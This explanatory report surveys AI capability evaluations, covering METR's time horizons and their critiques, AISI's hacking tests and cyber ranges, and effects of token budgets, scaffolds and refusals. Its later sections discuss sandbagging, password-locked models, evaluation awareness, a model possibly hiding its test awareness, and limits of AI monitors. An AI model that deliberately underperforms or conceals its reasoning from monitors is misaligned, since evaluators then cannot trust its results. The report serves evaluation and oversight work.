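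Earlier suites relied on timing people, which is very expensive for long tasks. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, or $24,000 at $150 an hour, and some of those attempts would fail. The original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts in total, which would cover fewer than 16 tasks of this length. The alternative is to estimate how long people would take. An estimate that is off by a factor of two shifts a task's length by one doubling, or 3.6 months of apparent progress. If the estimates were too long mainly for the longest tasks, the trend would look faster than it is, because only the newest models succeed at those tasks.

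In the update, the models did much worse on tasks that need judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed to understand them.

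The week-long horizon and the poor results on judgement can both be correct, so a longer horizon alone can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research.

METR had already started using other measures for this purpose. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September to test whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. The five tasks it used included a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated and a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

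The speedrun was also the basis for a measure that uses money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent achieves more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR counts the cost of running the agent, the computing power for experiments and the human labour, so the measure includes the cost of experiments that an agent wastes. The speedrun suits this measure because participants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps, and METR could ask them how much work each gain had taken. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but considers this figure very uncertain.

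Six models then started from an already well-optimised version of the code, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. These results come from one contest, rely on a rough estimate of human cost, and cover models that are no longer the newest. But this approach avoids two weaknesses of the time horizon, because it credits partial success and shows whether an agent keeps making progress when it has more to spend.

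### Does human time measure difficulty evenly?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

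The relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for a model is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. A curve with this flat section predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures tried. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals.

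METR's chart may still be a good record of how quickly ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks is more serious for the November results. The relation between difficulty and human time may not stay straight beyond the 30 hours covered by the old suite. If it is flat again between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement would carry models across that whole range, and their horizons would appear to jump. The relation could also become steeper, and real improvements would then hardly show. A check on METR's straight-line fit would not reveal either problem.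 Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time along with the horizons, which seems easy to do.

In other fields, the relation between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it may be too weak to use. METR itself found little correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

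### Unrealistic tasks and the people behind the timings

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR has timed people properly. Witkin disputes both assumptions and concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or pose an existential risk. His complaint about the timings also applies to the January suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in that suite and had to use an expert's estimate instead.

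METR has mostly answered that such flaws affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau. Horizons also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, with an even shorter doubling time. Agents' results on METR's own code were compatible with their horizons when METR measured task length by the time contractors took. These checks could detect only large differences, and Kwa and colleagues accepted that progress might be meaningfully slower on the tasks AI would have to automate to replace software engineers.

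The argument about growth is sound as long as the error in the human times is proportionally the same for every task. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. Correcting the error would lower each horizon by 3.3 doublings, so models would reach any given level about two years later at the old pace, or one year later at the new one. But Witkin's objection is stronger if the error varies with task length, and the timings are least reliable for the longest tasks.

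For a decision about a particular model, its current time horizon matters more than how fast horizons are growing. An accurate doubling time is little help to a developer who wants to know whether an agent can already do a week of research unaided. Figures from real work suggest that estimates of the current horizon may be far too high. Naam puts the 80% horizon at around nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October.

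### Is half the time good enough?

After the Mythos Preview result, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at the arbitrary success rate of 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and even more at 95%. In his view, reliability is the main problem with generative AI, and a chart that requires success only half the time doesn't address it. He also stressed that the chart covers only software tasks, and that some recent gains probably came from added tools, such as code interpreters, and not from the models alone.

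Naam is right that the 80% horizon remained easier to measure. He reads it as about four hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of the January suite. Switching to the 80% horizon would have kept the suite useful for longer.

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which it is hard to time people reliably. The curve for Opus 4.5, for example, implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Scoring errors in just 2% of tasks could also make a 99% success rate unreachable. Because the trends at 50% and 80% success are similar, METR expects the trend at higher rates to be similar too, but it has not measured this.

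The right success rate also depends on what the agent is for. A company that leaves an agent alone with an important system for a week needs it to succeed almost every time, and a 50% horizon makes such an agent look far more useful than it is. An attacker can often tolerate failure. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% chance of success would succeed at least once in seven attempts 99% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same task help much less than that, because agents tend to succeed at a given task either always or never, but an attacker with many possible targets can move on to the next one. For that kind of misuse, a 5% success rate might already be dangerous, and the 50% horizon would understate the risk.

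## How are an agent's hacking abilities tested?

Hacking tasks range from puzzles about a single weakness to simulated company networks that would take a human expert 20 hours. The larger tasks are closer to real attacks, but they take months to build, so testers have very few of them.

### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a string of text, called the "flag", in a program or on a machine that has a weakness. The agent can read the flag only by finding and exploiting the weakness, so the scorer only has to check whether the agent's answer matches the flag.

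The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models' hacking abilities with a suite of 96 short tasks. They cover finding flaws in software, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking websites, and cryptography. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons with older models. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with up to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten.

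Models moved up these levels quickly. Their success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported a similar rise on OpenAI's own challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

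AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, much as METR does for software tasks. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it calculated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using METR's method and ten security professionals.

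Two models then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 23 months at the February pace, but models got there within about eight months. This comparison somewhat overstates the acceleration, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it was released. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. The suite can't show which, because, like METR's, it has run out of hard tasks.

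These puzzles could help rule out hacking ability only while agents failed them. Success is much weaker evidence that an agent has that ability, because someone has already isolated the weakness and the agent knows it exists.

### Flaws in full-sized software

Most of the code in a widely used program is sound, and an attacker looking for a way in can't be sure that one exists.

Testers can measure what an agent misses by planting flaws in software themselves, though planted flaws may be easier or stranger than natural ones. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reported that the seven finalists' automated systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43. Teams had found 37% at the semifinal a year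 earlier. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, but testers can't turn that number into a success rate because nobody knows how many other flaws the software contained. For the same reason, a failed search for natural flaws proves very little, although a working exploit is proof of a real ability.

AISI has also tried several models on a real system that many users share. One model, using under £150 of tokens, found a chain of five separate steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI said its engineers found the route unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. This is a single case, but the skill involved resembles what AISI measures in its simulated networks, which is some evidence that those tests are relevant to real systems.

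Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, individual exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's average success rate was 100%, and Sol's was 85%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. That exception is awkward because OpenAI judged Astra to have met its Critical threshold, which concerns hardened targets. OpenAI based its own assessment on public and private benchmarks and expert judgment.

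### The Last Ones

Real intrusions usually involve dozens of actions on many machines, and an attacker has to use information from one machine to get into the next. AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether agents can do this. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with network access but no login details and has to reach a protected database.

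The designers planted a route of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that they grouped these steps into nine milestones, so that an agent gets credit for how far it went even if it never reaches the database. The agent runs in a simple scaffold with standard security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

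AISI estimates that the work would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the abstract of its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives an estimate of 14. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run in that paper, with a larger budget, reached step 22. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 of the 14 hours for those 22 steps and about 8 for the last ten.

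With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the whole range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It completed 2 of 10 attempts in the first results, reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and 3 of 10 in the figures AISI published in May. By then AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, from later in its training, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. Test results for one version may therefore not hold for the next, even when the name stays the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in later tests, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both came close to completing the range on average.

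AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models in February completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview failed as well, but it got stuck in the office part of the network and hardly reached the industrial part, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

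Partial scores can mislead when an agent stalls. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell from the scores whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because an attacker could fix the second problem with a better scaffold.

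### Why a small gain can look like a jump

Between February and May, the best result on The Last Ones rose from no complete runs to six in ten. Quite modest progress could explain most of that increase.

Suppose an agent has the same independent chance p of completing each step, and one failure ends the run. Its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish only about 3% of 32-step runs (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). To finish 30% of them, it would need p ≈ 0.963. On average, the agent completes p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) steps per run.

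| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 96.3% | 18.2 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 24.8 | 60% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% adds few complete runs, but the smaller increase from 90% to 96.3% multiplies them by nine. At any point in the table, making each step 1% more likely to succeed (from 90% to 90.9%, say) raises the chance of finishing by more than a third, because the gain compounds over 32 steps. The average number of steps completed rises more smoothly, which is a good reason to report it alongside complete runs.

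Recovering from mistakes has a similar effect. If an agent succeeds at 90% of steps but notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its success per step becomes 1 − 0.1² = 99%. It would then finish 72% of its runs instead of 3%, although it is no better at any single action.

Real runs don't fit this model exactly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a success rate of about 95.4% per step. An agent with equal and independent steps would then finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of ten. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to finishing 46% of runs, but it finished 30%. Results from ten runs can vary a lot by chance, but both agents finished less often than their averages imply. The most likely reasons are that a few steps are much harder than the rest, so runs tend to end in the same places, and that some runs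 use up their token budget before the last step.

A single hard step can also produce a jump. If every earlier model gets stuck at step 23 and a new one gets past it, the new model may complete entire runs even though it has learned only one new thing.

The number of steps in a range is partly the designers' choice. The newer Mythos Preview needed a success rate of about 98.4% per step to finish The Last Ones six times in ten, but only 84% per step to finish Cooling Tower three times in ten, so a step in Cooling Tower is a much bigger piece of work. A per-step rate from one range therefore can't be applied to another range or to a real network.

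### A range without a planted route

When designers plant a route through a test network, they guarantee that a solution exists, and they tend to build the route from known kinds of weakness. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers reportedly found no complete path to the goal.

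The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are on three separately administered networks. Its defences include single sign-on, a workstation reserved for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent's only guidance is its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research network.

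On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one more run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

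The chain arithmetic may explain part of this change from total failure to total success. On Irregular's individual exercises in attacking networks, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, a small difference that could become a large one over a long attack. But AISI also saw agents form hypotheses about how the defences worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If this is a new ability, better reliability at each step isn't the whole explanation. The results don't show whether it is, and without a planted route there is no fixed list of steps on which to compare the older model's failures with the newer models' successes.

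AISI set up a router wrongly, which also weakens the result. The agents could reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI now describes the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

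"Hardened" meant something different in Zero Energy than in Irregular's tests, where Astra failed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, but a claim about OpenAI's threshold depends heavily on the definition of "hardened".

### Do ranges overstate or understate the danger?

Ranges may exaggerate the danger, mainly because nobody is defending them. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no security staff and few defensive tools, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responds to what it detects. In a well-run company, the security team would have plenty of time to cut off the affected machines if an intruder kept setting off alarms for 15 hours, let alone 42.

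Irregular's results strengthen this objection. Astra's success rate on exercises in evading detection was 52%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 51%. The newer model reached 100% on the other two kinds of exercise but made no measurable progress on evasion, the skill that ranges mostly leave out. An agent that finds a route every time may still get caught about as often as its predecessor. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

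Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. Zero Energy has no careless employees or forgotten servers. Real networks are messier, which can confuse an agent that has practised on tidy simulations, but they also contain machines that nobody has updated for years. Most companies also depend on cloud services, which the range doesn't include, and it is hard to say whether these would make an attack easier or harder.

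Unlike the agents in a range, attackers can start again after a failure or move on to another target, so even 3 successes in 10 attempts on a network like The Last Ones is worrying. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). A skilled person could also help the agent past the one step where it stalls. AISI did not measure how much such help would improve its agents' results, or how much the agents would help a human attacker. It calls its findings on Zero Energy "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

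AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which most users of the public versions can't do. The test is therefore a poor guide to what criminals could do with those models today, though it may better indicate what they could do next year with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber abilities, but cautioned that the gap might widen after this spring's leaps. Haigh expects abilities like those of the Astra models to reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI.

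Much of this dispute comes from considering different victims. For a small organisation with old systems and nobody watching at night, a range without defenders is realistic, and the results probably understate the danger. For a bank with a round-the-clock security team, the results may badly overstate it. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. This claim concerns the weaker targets and fits the evidence from ranges well. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns the stronger targets, for which there is much less evidence.

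Better evidence would have to come from ranges with active defenders. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, but Zero Energy does not yet have real-time responses. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger separation between its networks and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. That will show whether agents can get in without the router error. To find out whether they can stay in, AISI would also need to add defenders and measure how long they take to notice an agent.

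## When does a low score understate what a model can do?

An agent that stalls halfway through The Last Ones may have run out of tokens. A small token budget, a poor scaffold, refusals, a lack of training for the task and deliberate underperformance can all hide an ability, and researchers have measured most of these effects.

### Too few tokens

If an agent's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI tested recent models with much larger token budgets than usual. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the budget, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On coding benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled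 off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most relevant to a danger threshold. AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to t^α, where t is the time a skilled person needs and α is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

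The token budget also has a large effect on time horizons. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace AISI estimated in February. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast horizons appear to grow. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. A low token limit is fine for comparing models, but a low score under that limit is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

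On the cyber ranges, AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, with no plateau by 100 million tokens, where testing stopped. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and gained Claude Opus 4.6 about six steps. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, at a cost of over $30,000 per run. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, though AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. There is also less data at the upper end, because AISI ran Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens but only five times each with up to 100 million.

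METR saw a different pattern when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier METR evaluation, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Most of METR's tasks were much shorter than The Last Ones, so the token budget probably wasn't limiting the model's score. Whether more tokens would still raise a score depends on both the model and the tasks, so testers have to check each time.

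### The wrong scaffold

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. These scores measure the model's efficiency relative to human players, not just the share of games it solved.

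The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the game history when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

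ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses run at maximum effort. Astra does better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

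ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Mixing the two harnesses leads to bad comparisons. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, when it was eight times as high on the Standard harness.

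A danger assessment should use the higher figure. OpenAI offers both settings to paying developers, so 99.9% is closer to what a competent user would get. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness where it could run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize cautions that this result reflects the model and its tools together. That makes it a poor comparison with people who had no such tools, but it is still relevant to a danger assessment because an attacker would use the tools too.

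A model does not always perform best in its developer's own software, though. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of under an hour in OpenAI's Codex tool, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but the gap between the estimates is large. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different work. Testers therefore need to try several scaffolds and use the best result.

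### Refusals

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a scorer that checks only for a correct answer counts a refusal as a failure. If a model could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but declined half of them at random, it would score 40%.

Refusals can lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do, so OpenAI's framework requires testing a version that almost never refuses. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. METR (2026) didn't publish a comparison of the two, so it is unclear how much refusals affect scores. The effect is probably small on ordinary software tasks, where there is little to refuse, and much larger on hacking tasks. Outright refusals are easy to find in a transcript, but a half-hearted attempt is harder to distinguish from a lack of skill.

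### Abilities that need training to bring out

A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out but a little training would. To test how well training brings out such abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) introduced a way to make one. A password-locked model is trained to use an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Testers then try to recover the ability without the password.

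In those early experiments, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a few good solutions often recovered the whole ability. It also recovered other abilities locked with the same password, or even with different ones. A handful of examples could hardly have taught the model a new subject, so the ability must have been there already. But Roger warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when testers have no good solutions to train on, such as when a model can do something no person can.

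Later results give less support for relying on any one method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, The Elicitation Game, in which prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not recover them. A new form of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models but recovered nothing from "circuit-broken" models, which divert their internal activity every time they process text.

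In November 2026, researchers compared several methods on both kinds of locked model, using two versions of the open-weight model Mistral: a base version and one trained to follow instructions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports these accuracies:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
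|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adjusting selected parts of the network | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Five worked examples did far better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, although Roger had found fine-tuning very effective, while on the circuit-broken base model fine-tuning did more than twice as well as the examples. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding noise improved the scores of models that researchers had told to underperform, but it was nearly useless in these tests. A tester who doesn't know why a model is failing should therefore try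 several methods and report the best result.

These experiments make the problem look easier than it is in practice. The researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, so they knew what to look for and roughly how well the model should do. A tester who fine-tunes a new model and finds no hidden ability doesn't know whether the method failed or there was none to find.

### Deliberate underperformance

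A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, though recognition is not evidence that it has done so. This recognition has become more common. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this less often in its written reasoning. In a statement quoted by the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be less visible to evaluators. Forkast concluded that the model had learned not to reveal its awareness, and noted that Sol reasons about how it will be graded more often than its predecessor does at the same reasoning effort. That is suggestive, but Apollo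 left both explanations open.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence besides test scores that METR used to assess GPT-5. An AI review of the model's private reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a list of questions about the model and its training, also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

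METR used the checklist again that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. An outside tester can hardly learn these facts from the test itself. METR assumed the answers were true without independently verifying them, so its conclusion depends on OpenAI's honesty and on what OpenAI's staff knew.

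METR reviewed the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, taken from two versions of the model, and used an AI monitor to look for signs of sandbagging in 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If the model had sandbagged in 5% of runs and the monitor caught 79% of those cases, the chance of finding none in 51 runs would be about 13% ((1 − 0.05 × 0.79)⁵¹ ≈ 0.13). With sandbagging in 1% of runs, the chance would be 67%. The review is therefore decent evidence against frequent sandbagging but weak evidence against rare sandbagging.

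Reading a model's reasoning also works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. METR has found some evidence that it does. When a model needed step-by-step reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice that use. In a later METR study, agents worked on a hidden side task alongside their main one, and detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. A monitor that is good enough for today's models may therefore miss more in stronger ones.

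METR gave more weight to how closely GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance matched expectations from earlier models, other benchmarks and OpenAI's own predictions. A model that underperformed only in METR's tests would have stood out. METR concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely, but it called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like.

By June 2026 METR was more worried about the testing method. OpenAI again provided private reasoning and answers to a questionnaire for METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model also misbehaved quite openly. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary testing before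 release could never settle whether it had, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How much elicitation is enough?

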